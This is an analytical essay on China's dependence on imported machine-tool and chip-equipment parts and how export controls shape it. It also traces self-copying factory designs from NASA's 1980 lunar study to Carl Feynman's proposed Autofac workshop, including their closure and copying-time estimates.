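China spent about $2.4 billion on imported controllers and other core components in 2025, roughly 9% of the value of the machine tools it made in 2024. That low share is a poor guide to what would happen if those imports stopped.

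Suppose a machine has 20 kinds of parts, each 5% of its cost, and the country builds 1,000 machines a year. Domestic plants supply 30% of the bearings and all of the other parts, so self-sufficiency is 96.5%. If foreign bearings stop arriving and builders have no substitute, output drops 70%, to 300 machines. Measured self-sufficiency rises to 100%, because those 300 machines are entirely domestic. The lowest domestic share among the indispensable parts, here 30%, predicts the fall in output much better than the average share does.

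With whole machines, too, a high domestic market share can coexist with complete dependence on foreign suppliers for one type. By CIC's figures, domestic suppliers had about 73% of China's market for computer-controlled machine tools in 2024. If they had made no five-axis machines, their share would still have been 68%, but China's aircraft-engine plants would have depended entirely on foreign suppliers for those machines.

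A builder who can't get the best bearings will use worse ones and sell a less accurate machine. Accurate bearings are made on accurate grinding machines, which run on accurate bearings. China imported $680 million of grinding machines in 2025.

### How a chip factory uses its machines

Chip factories build circuits in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a deposition machine adds a thin film and a lithography machine prints a pattern in a light-sensitive coating on top. An etching machine then removes the film wherever the coating has left it exposed, and inspection machines look for defects and measure whether the layers line up. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times, and a factory that lacks any one of these types of machine cannot make chips.

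| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese suppliers | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon and Canon (Japan) | SMEE, Yuliangsheng | older types only; newer ones on trial in 2025 |
| Etching | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | AMEC, Naura | strong, including some advanced uses |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Naura, Piotech | strong in many films, weaker in the hardest |
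| Inspection | KLA (US), Hitachi High-Tech (Japan) | Skyverse, Jingce | small share, mostly for less advanced chips |

Press reports in January 2026 put the domestic share of China's chip-equipment purchases at about 35% in 2025, with more than 40% in etching and deposition. As with machine tools, the share varies widely by type, and it is far lower in lithography and inspection. The domestic equipment also contains imported parts. Etching machines need special valves, power supplies and ceramics, and lithography machines need lenses and light sources that only a few companies can make.

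The narrowest line a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly *k* × *wavelength*/*aperture* wide. The aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in, and *k* depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25. The table uses a *k* of 0.3.

| Type of machine | Wavelength, nanometers | Aperture | Narrowest line, nanometers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 193 | 0.93 | 62 |
| Immersion (water under the lens) | 193 | 1.35 | 43 |
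| Extreme ultraviolet | 13.5 | 0.33 | 12 |

The Chinese government's 2015 technology roadmap, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, listed 90-nanometer, immersion and extreme ultraviolet lithography machines as goals. A 2024 catalogue from China's industry ministry includes a domestic machine with a resolution of 65 nanometers, about what a dry (non-immersion) machine can do. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, was testing an immersion machine from the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng. Most of its parts were Chinese, but some came from abroad.

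Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype nearly filled a factory floor and produced extreme ultraviolet light, but it had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

SMIC already makes advanced chips without extreme ultraviolet light. It exposes a layer several times, shifting the pattern slightly each time, mostly on immersion machines bought from ASML. A layer that needs four exposures takes about four times as much lithography time as a layer that needs one. Each exposure also adds a chance of misalignment, which lowers the yield, the share of chips that work. SMIC cannot freely buy more of these machines, so every extra exposure reduces its output.

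### What export controls changed

Foreign countries have limited sales of advanced machine tools to China for decades. Sun (2025) writes that Western countries allowed China to buy only equipment one or two generations behind their own. Caixin reports that by May 2025 the United States and other countries had put 30 major Chinese machine-tool companies on sanctions lists. Controls on chip equipment are more recent.

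| Date | Government | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Netherlands | no license for ASML to ship extreme ultraviolet machines to China |
| October 2022 | United States | limits on equipment for advanced chips, and on parts for Chinese equipment makers |
| July 2023 | Japan | licenses for 23 types of equipment |
| 2023–24 | Netherlands | licenses for immersion machines, the newest first and then some older ones |
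| December 2024 | United States | more equipment types, advanced memory chips, and 140 more organizations, including Naura |

The American limits on parts are meant to stop China from making its own chipmaking equipment. An embargo on finished equipment alone would have left companies such as AMEC free to buy foreign valves and power supplies.

Chinese companies first responded by buying whatever foreign equipment they still could. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 41% in 2024. According to the trade association SEMI, China spent nearly $50 billion on chip equipment in 2024, over 40% of the world total. Much of China's current chip output therefore comes from foreign machines already installed. These machines will need spare parts and servicing for as long as they run, which gives foreign governments another way to apply pressure.

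### Chips at Horinger

The effect on output is visible at a data center that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has built at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its computing capacity for the research group Epoch AI. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on its roofs, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and matched the opening dates with Huawei's chip sales.

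The estimate for the Huawei Horinger site is about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these equal about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The table compares the site with the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, using Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and *Colossus 2* (2026).

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
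|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity, in H100 chips | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing, megawatts | 170 | 946 |
| Capital cost, $ billion | 6.4 | 35.8 |
| H100 equivalents per megawatt | about 480 | about 1,180 |
| Cost per H100 equivalent | about $79,000 | about $32,000 |

Horinger has 18% of the other site's power but only 7% of its computing capacity. By these estimates, a unit of computing requires about two and a half times as much money and power at Horinger.

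Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Even if Huawei had put them all at one site, they would equal about 690,000 H100s, or roughly 60% of Colossus 2. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total production of computing power at about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

Supply limits sales of Huawei's AI chips. Huawei has put off selling them abroad because it cannot meet demand in China, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips, more than Horinger holds, but TechNode (2026) reports that the schedule depends on how many Huawei can produce.

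Horinger is also too favorable a test of what China could make by itself. In 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart samples of the 910C and found processor parts from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei and its suppliers had stockpiled such parts before the controls tightened.

As China replaces one missing input, a shortage of another limits production. Huawei is currently short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. But it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory to widen from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period, because Huawei is limited to older manufacturing processes.

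### The cost in time, money and quality

The hardest replacements have taken well over a decade.

| Task | Period | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting machine-tool import dependence from 36% to 21% | 2012–2024 | 12 |
| Raising the domestic share of high-end controllers from under 1% to 32% | 2009–2022 | 13 |
| AMEC, from its founding to etching machines good enough for TSMC's leading factories | 2004–2018 | 14 |
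| Immersion lithography, from the start of a national chip-equipment program to factory trials | 2008–2025 | 17 |
| ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, from prototype to chips on sale | 2001–2019 | 18 |

ASML had suppliers in many countries and no export controls to work around. A Chinese team knows that the machine works and roughly how, so getting from the Shenzhen prototype to chips may take less than 18 years. But a 2028 date would mean doing it in about three.

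China's chip funds are far larger than its support for machine tools. The state's three national chip funds have raised about 690 billion yuan ($95 billion) since 2014. Chen and colleagues describe a single national machine-tool fund of 15 billion yuan and about 6.5 billion yuan in tax relief. Neither total includes provincial subsidies or cheap loans, and much of the chip money went to companies outside the equipment industry.

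The losses in quality are harder to add up. Chen and colleagues find that Chinese machine tools still break down more often and lose their accuracy sooner than the best foreign ones, while Chinese companies have too much capacity for cheap models. According to China Briefing's *China's Machine Tool Industry*, the average machine tool that China exported in 2021 cost about $300, and the average import cost $76,700. The exports must include a great many small workshop tools, so the ratio exaggerates the gap between comparable machines. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese AI chips as unstable and poorly documented, which slows engineers down even when the hardware is good enough.

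### Whether the controls slow China or speed it up

Supporters of export controls point to China's shortage of chips. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculates that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Somala and Bye's ratio of 25 to one, unless Nvidia's output also grows several-fold by then, but both estimates imply a gap of many years. CFR also estimates that China's own factories could not match the computing power of three million Nvidia H200 chips before 2028 or 2029.

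The other reading is that the controls gave Chinese equipment makers the customers they had lacked. An older CSET study found that perfecting a chip-making machine takes years of testing in a buyer's factory, and that Chinese companies struggled to find buyers willing to help. Factory managers had little reason to risk a batch of wafers on a new Chinese etching machine when they could order a proven American one, but after 2022 they might not be able to get the American one. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese authorities were also requiring chip makers to use at least 50% domestic equipment when they added capacity.

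China is also replacing imported chips with domestic ones. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips fell from 95% to zero, according to its chief executive. Caixin reports that the Chinese chip designer Cambricon received an order for 200,000 chips from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and made its first profit.

Machine tools are much weaker evidence that pressure speeds up substitution. All About Industries credits foreign trade barriers with pushing Chinese manufacturers toward domestic machines. But China began its research project in 2009 and published its roadmap in 2015, and its import dependence was falling before the United States tightened its restrictions in 2018. A large and growing home market probably explains more. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (2025) lists high-end machine tools among the fields where China still depends heavily on foreign companies.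 It finds that Chinese companies advanced fastest where they had a big market, heavy investment or a new industry with no established leader, as with electric cars. In extreme ultraviolet lithography, they face ASML, which has a monopoly and a twenty-year start.

The two readings are compatible because they apply to different periods. In the 2020s, the controls have left China with fewer and more expensive chips than it could have bought. They have also moved tens of billions of dollars of orders to Chinese equipment makers, which should leave China less dependent in the 2030s if those companies master lithography and inspection. The gain is already visible in etching and deposition. China would have had to start from a prototype in extreme ultraviolet lithography even without the American rules of 2022, because the Dutch government had already blocked the sale.

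China can also protect its supply of foreign machines, without making them all itself, by restricting rare-earth exports. Foreign makers of chip equipment need rare earths for their motors, and China's 2026–30 plan calls for strengthening the country's advantages in them. In October 2025 China announced much wider licensing of rare-earth exports, with special scrutiny of uses in advanced chips. Within weeks it suspended the new rules for a year, after the United States agreed to suspend a rule that would have extended US sanctions to thousands more Chinese-owned companies.

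## NASA's 1980 design for a lunar factory that copies itself

China can still buy most of the machines it does not make, but a factory on the Moon would have to make its machines from local soil or wait for a rocket to bring them. In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education brought engineers and academics to the University of Santa Clara in California for ten weeks to study automation in space. One team worked out how a lunar factory might copy itself. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) published the design in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*.

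The team sketched two kinds of factory. One was a large plant that would run on gigawatts of solar power and build complete copies of itself nearby. The other would start small and grow outward. Rockets would land a 100-tonne "seed", which would unfold into a disc 120 meters across. Freitas and Merkle explain that no single machine in this factory could copy itself, but together the machines could make every machine in it.

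### From lunar soil to new machines

Mining robots, which resemble front loaders, dig up the top two or three meters of soil in a ring around the factory. They carry the soil to the factory and bring the waste back to fill the pit. In the chemical section, an electric field separates the powdered soil into minerals. Hydrofluoric acid then breaks the minerals down, and further steps yield silicon and metals such as aluminum, iron and magnesium.

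The fabrication section turns these materials into parts. A robot shapes plaster molds with a pattern or by carving, and solar furnaces melt the aluminum that fills most of them. A laser trims any parts that need a finer finish. Another machine deposits aluminum vapor in thin sheets, which a laser slices into wire. Thread spun from molten rock insulates the wire. A separate plant makes computer chips.

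Robots in the assembly section put the parts together, and mobile robots install the new machines at the edge of the factory. Five paving robots extend the floor by melting soil into slabs with focused sunlight. A canopy of solar cells covers the whole factory and supplies its electricity.

| Part of the seed | Estimated mass, tonnes |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Solar canopy | 22 |
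| Parts fabrication, without chips | 0.1–20.4 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 6.1–7.2 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Total | 63–146 |

The total leaves out the chip plant, which the team put at 3 tonnes in one place and 7 tonnes in another.

The power estimates vary even more, from about 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts, mostly because of the chemical section. The team settled on 1.7 megawatts, the output of a canopy the size of the seed at 150 watts per square meter. A factory that needed 11.5 megawatts would require a canopy nearly seven times as large as its floor.

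### Where the one-year copying time came from

The team assumed, rather than calculated, that the seed would take one year to copy itself. Like the seed's mass of 100 tonnes, this was a trial value. Freitas and Zachary (1981) explain that the team chose this mass because four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much, and because it lay between earlier estimates of 15 to 107 tonnes for partly self-copying lunar factories and 433 tonnes for a self-copying interstellar probe. A much smaller seed would have needed a different design, because the smallest practical acid plant weighed about a tonne and the seed already had two of 1.25 tonnes each.

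The team then estimated that making 100 tonnes of machinery a year would take 63 to 146 tonnes of equipment. That range includes the assumed seed mass of 100 tonnes, so the two trial values are at least consistent. A 146-tonne seed would take about a year and a half to copy itself.

The factory would process 4,000 tonnes of soil a year. A round trip to a pit 20 kilometers away would take eight hours, including time for repairs and other work, so the robots would have to bring in about 3.7 tonnes per trip. The team calculated that loaders weighing 4.4 tonnes in total could do this. It also assumed that the average part weighs 100 grams, so the seed would contain a million parts and the casting robot would have about half a minute to make the mold for each one.

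The year in these calculations is a year of working time. The canopy produces no electricity during the lunar night, which lasts about two weeks, and the design included no way to store enough power to keep the factory running, so one working year takes two calendar years. The seed would need one working year to unpack and another to copy itself, so it would finish its first copy four calendar years after landing.

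Growth after that depends on how soon new machines start work. If each seed builds a copy that starts work only when complete, the factory doubles every working year. If new machines help as soon as the robots install them, the factory grows about 2.7-fold per working year, doubling every 0.69 working years, or 1.4 calendar years. After ten working years, output would be about 51,000 tonnes a year in the slower case and 1.2 million in the faster one. The team's statement that output could reach a million tonnes a year in "just 10 years" refers to the faster case and to working years, which would take 20 calendar years.

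Freitas and Merkle later compared copying time with mass for 126 biological species and nine real or proposed machines. Their trend line gives a copying time of about ten years for anything that weighs 100 tonnes. Because most of the data come from living things, the trend is a poor guide to factories, but there are no better data because no one has built a machine of this size that copies itself.

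### Matter, energy and information

The team divided closure, the share of a factory's needs that it can supply itself, into three kinds. A factory has matter closure if it can make all of its own parts from the materials around it. It has energy closure if it can generate enough power in the right form, and information closure if it can direct all the work. A fully closed factory still takes in sunlight and soil from its surroundings, but it collects them itself.

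On the Moon, energy closure depends on matter closure, because the factory can power its next copy only if it can make another 22-tonne canopy of solar cells.

For information closure, the team estimated that the seed would need about 16 billion bits of computer memory to operate and 272 billion bits to store its complete description. That is 2 and 34 gigabytes, which now fit on a cheap memory card. Software was a much bigger problem in 1980, since the mining robots would have had to find their way around boulders and their own pits. The team noted that people on Earth could control the machines remotely instead. The factory would then copy its hardware but take its instructions from outside, so its information closure would be only partial.

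Each kind of closure has to pass three tests, and a failure calls for a different remedy in each case.

| Test | Question | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative | Can the factory make every part? | Add a machine that makes the missing part |
| Quantitative | Can it make enough of them? | Add more machines |
| Throughput | Can it make them fast enough? | Allow more copying time or redesign the machines |

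A factory may pass the first test and fail the others. For example, a factory with one small furnace can make heat-resistant bricks, but it may not be able to make the thousand bricks that the next copy needs by the end of the year.

### Filling one gap opens others

The team turned these tests into a design procedure. Engineers start with a rough list of machines and ask whether the factory can assemble all of them, make their parts, extract the materials and mine the minerals. They also ask whether it can handle transport, inspection, storage, repair, computer control and power. When an answer is no, they usually add a machine, then ask all the questions again about that machine. Once every answer is yes, they remove any equipment the factory can do without.

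If the factory cannot make ball bearings, the engineers have to add a grinding machine, which needs abrasive wheels, hardened steel and accurate bearings of its own. Hardening the steel takes a furnace, and the furnace needs a heat-resistant lining. Each addition also makes the factory heavier, so the next copy requires more soil, electricity and floor space.

The process ends only if making each part, including each added part, requires fewer than one new part on average. If that average is *r*, the final design has 1/(1 − *r*) times as many parts as the first list. The list doubles at *r* = 0.5 and grows tenfold at *r* = 0.9.

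Two NASA engineers, Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro, argued that the list of machines needed must end. Existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, and some machines can make more than one kind, so a finite set of machines can make them all. This is true but of little use to a designer, because the whole world's industry is also a finite set of machines. The team acknowledged that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

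The team also did not complete its own procedure of listing every part of the seed and showing how the factory would make it, which would have taken tens of thousands of hours. It instead took a general list of machine parts, such as bolts, shafts, springs and pipes, and argued that casting, laser cutting, vapor deposition and extrusion could produce them.

That argument is weakest for precision parts. Plaster casting is accurate to about a tenth of a millimeter on small parts, but the balls in a good bearing have to be round to within a thousandth of a millimeter. One of the team's questions for later research was whether a self-copying factory could work without any ball bearings or other precision parts.

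### Why the last few percent of materials cost so much

The team analyzed chemical elements much more thoroughly than parts. For each element, the soil needed per kilogram of product is

*share of the product* / (*share of the soil* × *fraction recovered*).

The design uses aluminum wire instead of copper because aluminum makes up nearly 7% of the soil on the Moon's dark plains, while copper makes up only about 14 parts per million. If the factory's machines were 1% copper and the chemical plant recovered 93% of the copper in the soil, each kilogram of machinery would take about 750 kilograms of soil. The mining robots would then weigh about 80 tonnes instead of 4.4.

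The team calculated how much soil would supply every element for three different mixes of materials.

| Mix of materials | Elements | Soil per kilogram of product, kg |
|---|---|---|
| American industry, 1972–76 | 84 | 2,984 |
| American consumption in 1968, without fuels | 28 | 1,631 |
| The lunar factory | 18 | 45 |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would supply more than 90% of the product by weight, and nearly all the digging would be for the rest. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to import 5–10% of the materials from Earth, and that a factory aiming at full closure should use as few elements as possible and choose common ones.

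Even with 18 elements, the factory would have had barely enough hydrogen. The 4,000 tonnes of soil it processed each year would contain about 200 kilograms of hydrogen. The team expected to use 95% of that, mainly in water, ammonia and acids, which left 5% for leaks and other losses. A burst pipe in the chemical plant could therefore have stopped the factory from copying itself.

Later discoveries make this shortage much less serious. In 2009 NASA crashed a rocket stage into a permanently dark crater near the Moon's south pole, and instruments detected about 5.6% water in the material thrown up. At that concentration, 32 tonnes of soil would contain 200 kilograms of hydrogen. Some ridges near the poles also get sunlight for most of the year, so a factory there could work for more than half the time. But to get the water, robots would have to dig in craters far colder than −150 °C.

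### What the 90–96% estimates measured

The often-repeated estimate that space industry could reach 90–96% closure comes from three studies from 1979 and 1980, which Freitas and Zachary list. The aerospace company General Dynamics did one, researchers at MIT did another, and the physicist Gerard O'Neill and colleagues did the third. The studies covered particular products, such as large satellites, that factories in space could make from lunar materials.

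None of those factories copied itself. A closure of 96% meant that only 4% of the materials had to come from Earth, not that the factory could make 96% of its own machinery. A solar power satellite is largely metal frames and solar cells, but a factory also contains motors, bearings, lasers and controllers, so its closure would probably be lower.

Even 96% closure would not be enough for long, because imports would grow with the factory. If a 100-tonne factory doubles every working year and 4% of each new machine comes from Earth, it needs 4 tonnes of imports in the first year of copying and about 2,050 tonnes in the tenth. The tenth year's cargo would take more than 80 Apollo missions, based on the team's estimate of what Apollo could carry. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of closure, and how much the factory could add if Earth sent only 4 tonnes a year.

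| Closure by weight | Imports in year 1, tonnes | Imports in year 5, tonnes | Imports in year 10, tonnes | Most it could add per year with 4 tonnes of imports, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 160 | 5,120 | 40 |
| 96% | 4 | 64 | 2,048 | 100 |
| 99% | 1 | 16 | 512 | 400 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 1.6 | 51 | 4,000 |

With 96% closure and 4 tonnes of cargo a year, the factory would add 100 tonnes every year and weigh 1,100 tonnes after ten years. With unlimited imports, it would double every year and weigh 102,400 tonnes. Rocket cargo limits its growth just as foreign exchange limits the growth of a country that imports machine parts. To keep doubling on 4 tonnes of cargo a year, the factory would have to halve the imported share every year, from 4% in the first year to less than 0.01% in the tenth.

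### Why chips come first on the import list

When rockets carry the missing parts, the best parts to import are light ones that take heavy equipment to make. The systems engineer George Friedman, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, concluded that a young factory should import chips rather than the equipment that makes them. Freitas and Merkle put the weight of that equipment at about 35,000 times the weight of the chips it produces.

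The ratio alone is not decisive, because the equipment keeps working. Freitas and Merkle calculate that a machine making one chip a minute would produce its own weight in chips in 24 days, assuming each chip weighs about an ounce. If each chip weighed a gram, it would take nearly two years.

A growing factory would eventually need so many chips that landing a chip plant would take less weight than landing the chips. Suppose chips make up 0.1% of the factory, or 100 kilograms in the first copy. If the factory doubles every year, total chip shipments pass 7 tonnes in the seventh year, which is the larger of the 1980 estimates for the weight of a chip plant. The plant would also have to be able to copy itself, or the factory would need to import chip-making machines instead of chips.

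Seven tonnes also looks very low for a plant that makes modern chips. ASML's newest lithography machine weighs about 150 tonnes, more than the entire seed, and lithography is only one step in making a chip. A lunar plant could make much cruder chips with lighter equipment, but it would need more chips to do the same work.

### Later designs

Later designers mostly changed what the factory would have to make and when. In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a system of small machines that would cover a desert on Earth with solar panels, using elements from ordinary dirt. Freitas and Merkle put the machines' mass at about 20 kilograms and their copying time at about four and a half months. They also note that the closure analysis dealt largely with whether the system could obtain the right materials, and much less with whether it could make enough of every part.

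In 2013 the NASA physicist Philip Metzger and colleagues dropped the requirement that the first machines be able to copy themselves. Their plan starts with simple equipment controlled remotely from Earth and makes each generation more self-sufficient than the last. Electronics are among the last imports to be replaced. In their model, 12 tonnes of cargo delivered over about 20 years grows into 156 tonnes of lunar industry, which is a closure of about 92% by weight over the whole period. With faster manufacturing, 41 tonnes of cargo grows into as much as 40,000 tonnes, a closure of up to about 99.9%. These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly each generation can take over the work of making the next, so they do not confirm the older estimates. In the model, a low starting closure matters little if it rises quickly enough.

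Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, would remove chips from the import list by replacing them with vacuum tubes. Tubes can be made from only a few materials, such as glass, nickel and tungsten, with much less precise equipment than chips require. Ellery's design would import little more than salt, which supplies chemicals that the factory recycles.

But tubes are far larger than transistors. ENIAC, an American computer of the 1940s, had about 18,000 tubes and weighed about 27 tonnes, while the 1980 seed needed 16 billion bits of memory to run. Ellery proposes simpler analog circuits that imitate networks of nerve cells, but they would still have to control mining, chemistry and assembly. Using tubes makes matter closure easier, but it also makes information closure harder unless computers on Earth do most of the computing.

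### What engineers have built

The 1980 team proposed to work up to a self-copying factory on Earth in four stages.

| Stage | What the robots start with | What they must make |
|---|---|---|
| A | ready-made modules | a copy of the robot, which then makes another copy |
| B | more kinds of ready-made parts | copies and useful products |
| C | metal bars, sheets and ingots | all the parts, including those of the machines that make parts |
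| D | soil and ore | everything, including the materials |

The team thought that a first demonstration with ready-made modules would take about five years and cost $5–50 million in 1980 dollars. In the early 2000s, Jackrit Suthakorn and Gregory Chirikjian at Johns Hopkins University did something similar on a very small scale, building a Lego robot that assembled a copy of itself from a few prepared modules. It copied itself far faster than the trend for its mass would suggest, and Freitas and Merkle point out that copying time also depends on how much of the work suppliers have already done. Chirikjian also designed a lunar factory for NASA, with robots, a refining and casting plant, and solar power, but it was never built.

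Industry has made more progress with assembly than with closure. Freitas and Zachary describe a plant that the Japanese company Fanuc was about to open near Mount Fuji, where robots would make other robots with about 100 people supervising. Fanuc still uses robots to make robots, but it buys precision gears and other parts from other companies.

The space company Blue Origin said in 2023 that it had made solar cells and wire from imitation lunar soil. Its reactor melts the soil and uses electricity to separate iron, silicon and aluminum from oxygen. In September 2025 the company reported that the system had passed its critical design review, the last major check before construction. The system could supply material for a canopy, but it would not make the reactor's own parts.

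No one has carried out stage C or D with a complete factory, perhaps partly because of the cost. Freitas and Merkle estimate that an ordinary machine shop or industrial park might copy itself in a few months to a year, so a millionfold expansion, which takes 20 doublings, would take between 2 and 20 years. An investor would have to pay skilled operators for that whole time before selling anything, and the resulting factory might already be out of date. On Earth, it is usually cheaper to buy the missing parts, and designs for a small self-copying workshop start from that assumption.

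## The Autofac: a small workshop that copies itself from bought-in parts

In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, Carl Feynman (2024) proposed a metal workshop that would use bought-in parts where it could not make its own. It would measure a meter on each side and weigh about 50 kilograms. Feynman, an engineer who had worked on robots and supercomputers, called it the Autofac, after the automatic factories in a 1955 story by Philip K. Dick.

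To start a copy, someone feeds a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts through the Autofac's front door. The Autofac builds an empty shed against its back door, then spends about a month making machines and installing them in the shed. About 10 of the 60 kilograms come out as scrap and used lubricant. Feynman expected each Autofac to make at least seven copies before it wore out, and to earn money between copies by making metal parts to order.

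| Job | Equipment |
|---|---|
| Handling and assembly | a robot 30 centimeters tall with two arms, hand tools, a lever press |
| Cutting | a three-axis milling machine, a lathe, a tool grinder, a hand-turned axis for cutting gears |
| Forming | machines for rolling sheet and drawing wire, a thread-rolling tool |
| Bearings and motors | a ball-grinding attachment for the grinder, a winding attachment for the lathe |
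| Hardening | an oven |

The Autofac is close to stage C of NASA's plan, in which robots make every part from metal bars and sheets. But the Autofac makes no castings or electronics, so it needs processors, cameras, radios and motor controllers from outside. It also needs copper wire, grinding wheels, abrasive powder, insulation, paint and 3 kilowatts of electricity.

An AI model, running mostly in a distant data center, would replace the machinist. Existing software would keep track of thousands of tasks and turn the design of each part into tool movements. The AI would clamp parts, notice faults and ask a person for help when it got stuck. If the number of Autofacs doubled every five weeks and the number of helpers stayed the same, each machine's requests would have to halve every five weeks. Feynman planned to share every solution with all the machines, but called this "a hope and only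 a hope". He also thought the plan infeasible unless the AI was close to human ability in all areas.

### Where the five weeks come from

Feynman first estimated how long a machinist would take to duplicate an ordinary machine shop. He took the price of the shop's machines, subtracted the cost of the steel and treated the rest as wages. The answer was about a year, and a professional machinist agreed. He then divided by five because the Autofac is smaller and by four because it never sleeps, and doubled the result because robots are clumsy:

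1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 year, or about five weeks.

The starting figure of a year could be wrong in either direction. The price of a machine includes profit, transport and bought-in electronics as well as wages, so it overstates the work. But the factories that built those machines had specialized equipment, and a machinist in a general workshop would need more hours. Motor cores, for example, are stacks of thin steel plates, which factories stamp out in large numbers. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that cutting each plate on a milling machine would take far too long. Feynman agreed and said the Autofac could roll its own sheet, but it would still have to cut out the plates.

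The division by five depends on tools moving at the same speed over shorter distances. A part that is a fifth as long, wide and high contains 1/125 as much metal. The smaller milling machine makes a cut a fifth as wide and a fifth as deep, so it removes 1/25 as much metal per minute and finishes in a fifth of the time. The workshop's mass falls from 6,250 kilograms to 50.

This is why Feynman preferred a tiny workshop even if it wasted material. A full-size workshop run by robots would copy itself in about 26 weeks. Starting from one of each, a year of copying would produce about 1,000 Autofacs with a total weight of 50 tonnes, and four full-size workshops with a total weight of 25 tonnes. After two years, the Autofacs would weigh about 50,000 tonnes and the full-size workshops about 100 tonnes. The Autofacs could then build larger versions of themselves to make larger products. He stopped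 at one-fifth scale because even smaller machines would need watchmakers' techniques.

Some things do not shrink well:

- **Motors.** When everything shrinks fivefold, a spindle needs 1/125 of the torque. With the same current per unit of wire cross-section, a motor a fifth as long provides only 1/625. It would have to be about 30% of its original length instead of 20%, which makes it more than three times as heavy relative to the rest of the machine.
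- **Ovens.** An oven a fifth as wide, with walls a fifth as thick, loses 25 times as much heat per unit of volume. Feynman considered this tolerable because the oven is a small part of the workshop.
- **Steel furnaces.** Molten steel cools too quickly in small amounts. Feynman guessed that a furnace should hold at least a cubic meter, or nearly 8 tonnes, which is enough for over 100 Autofacs.
- **Tolerances.** A bearing ball a fifth as wide has to be five times as accurate, in thousandths of a millimeter, to fit equally well.
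- **Thinking and checking.** A small part takes as long to inspect as a large one, and the AI takes as long to decide what to do with it.

The division by four compares a 168-hour week with a 40-hour week, so it assumes the Autofac hardly ever stops. Another commenter had worked for a company that spent more than a decade trying to fully automate its machining. Its machines often ran unattended for six hours or more, but operators still changed cutting tips once or twice a shift, then spent 30 to 60 minutes getting parts back to the right size. Sometimes they had to clear tangled metal shavings every 15 minutes. The automated machines still outproduced manual ones, so continuous running is an advantage, though probably less than a fourfold one.

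Doubling the time to allow for clumsiness looks optimistic for current robots. The Chinese robot maker UBTECH said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 humanoids were at most half as efficient as human workers, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Industry executives quoted in *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026) said humanoids struggle when a task departs from its programmed routine, as clearing tangled shavings often does. But a robot's clumsiness does not slow a lathe while it is cutting.

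The table shows how the copying time changes under less favorable assumptions.

| Assumption | Copying time, weeks | Autofacs after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Feynman's estimate | 5 | 1,024 |
| The Autofac works 60% of the time | 9 | 64 |
| A fifth of the work gets no faster at small scale | 9 | 47 |
| Robots take four times as long as a machinist, not twice | 10 | 32 |
| All three changes | 31 | 3 |

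Five weeks is therefore close to a best case. Even 31 weeks would be fast, but the workshop's suppliers do much of the work. Neither time is comparable with Binder's estimate of about a year for a whole economy, which has to make its own steel and chips.

### A million tonnes of outside parts

Feynman expected the Autofac's inputs to be 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else by weight. He got these shares by scaling down the whole American economy's use of materials, not by listing the parts of an Autofac. This probably understates the electronics, since the American economy puts a great deal of steel into buildings and cars, while a small workshop full of robot arms and motors uses a different mix. A commenter added that the United States imports many of its electronics, so its industry is not a self-sufficient model to scale down.

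Feynman imagined putting the first Autofac on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic. After a year there would be 1,000 of them, and they would start building a steel mill and windmills. From then on, people would only have to send a "starter pack" of about a kilogram for each new Autofac. Two years later there would be a billion.

A billion starter packs weigh a million tonnes. Feynman's percentages imply a larger figure, because he included everything except steel in the pack, and 8% of a 60-kilogram package is 4.8 kilograms. With the lubricant, a billion Autofacs would need almost 5 million tonnes of outside inputs.

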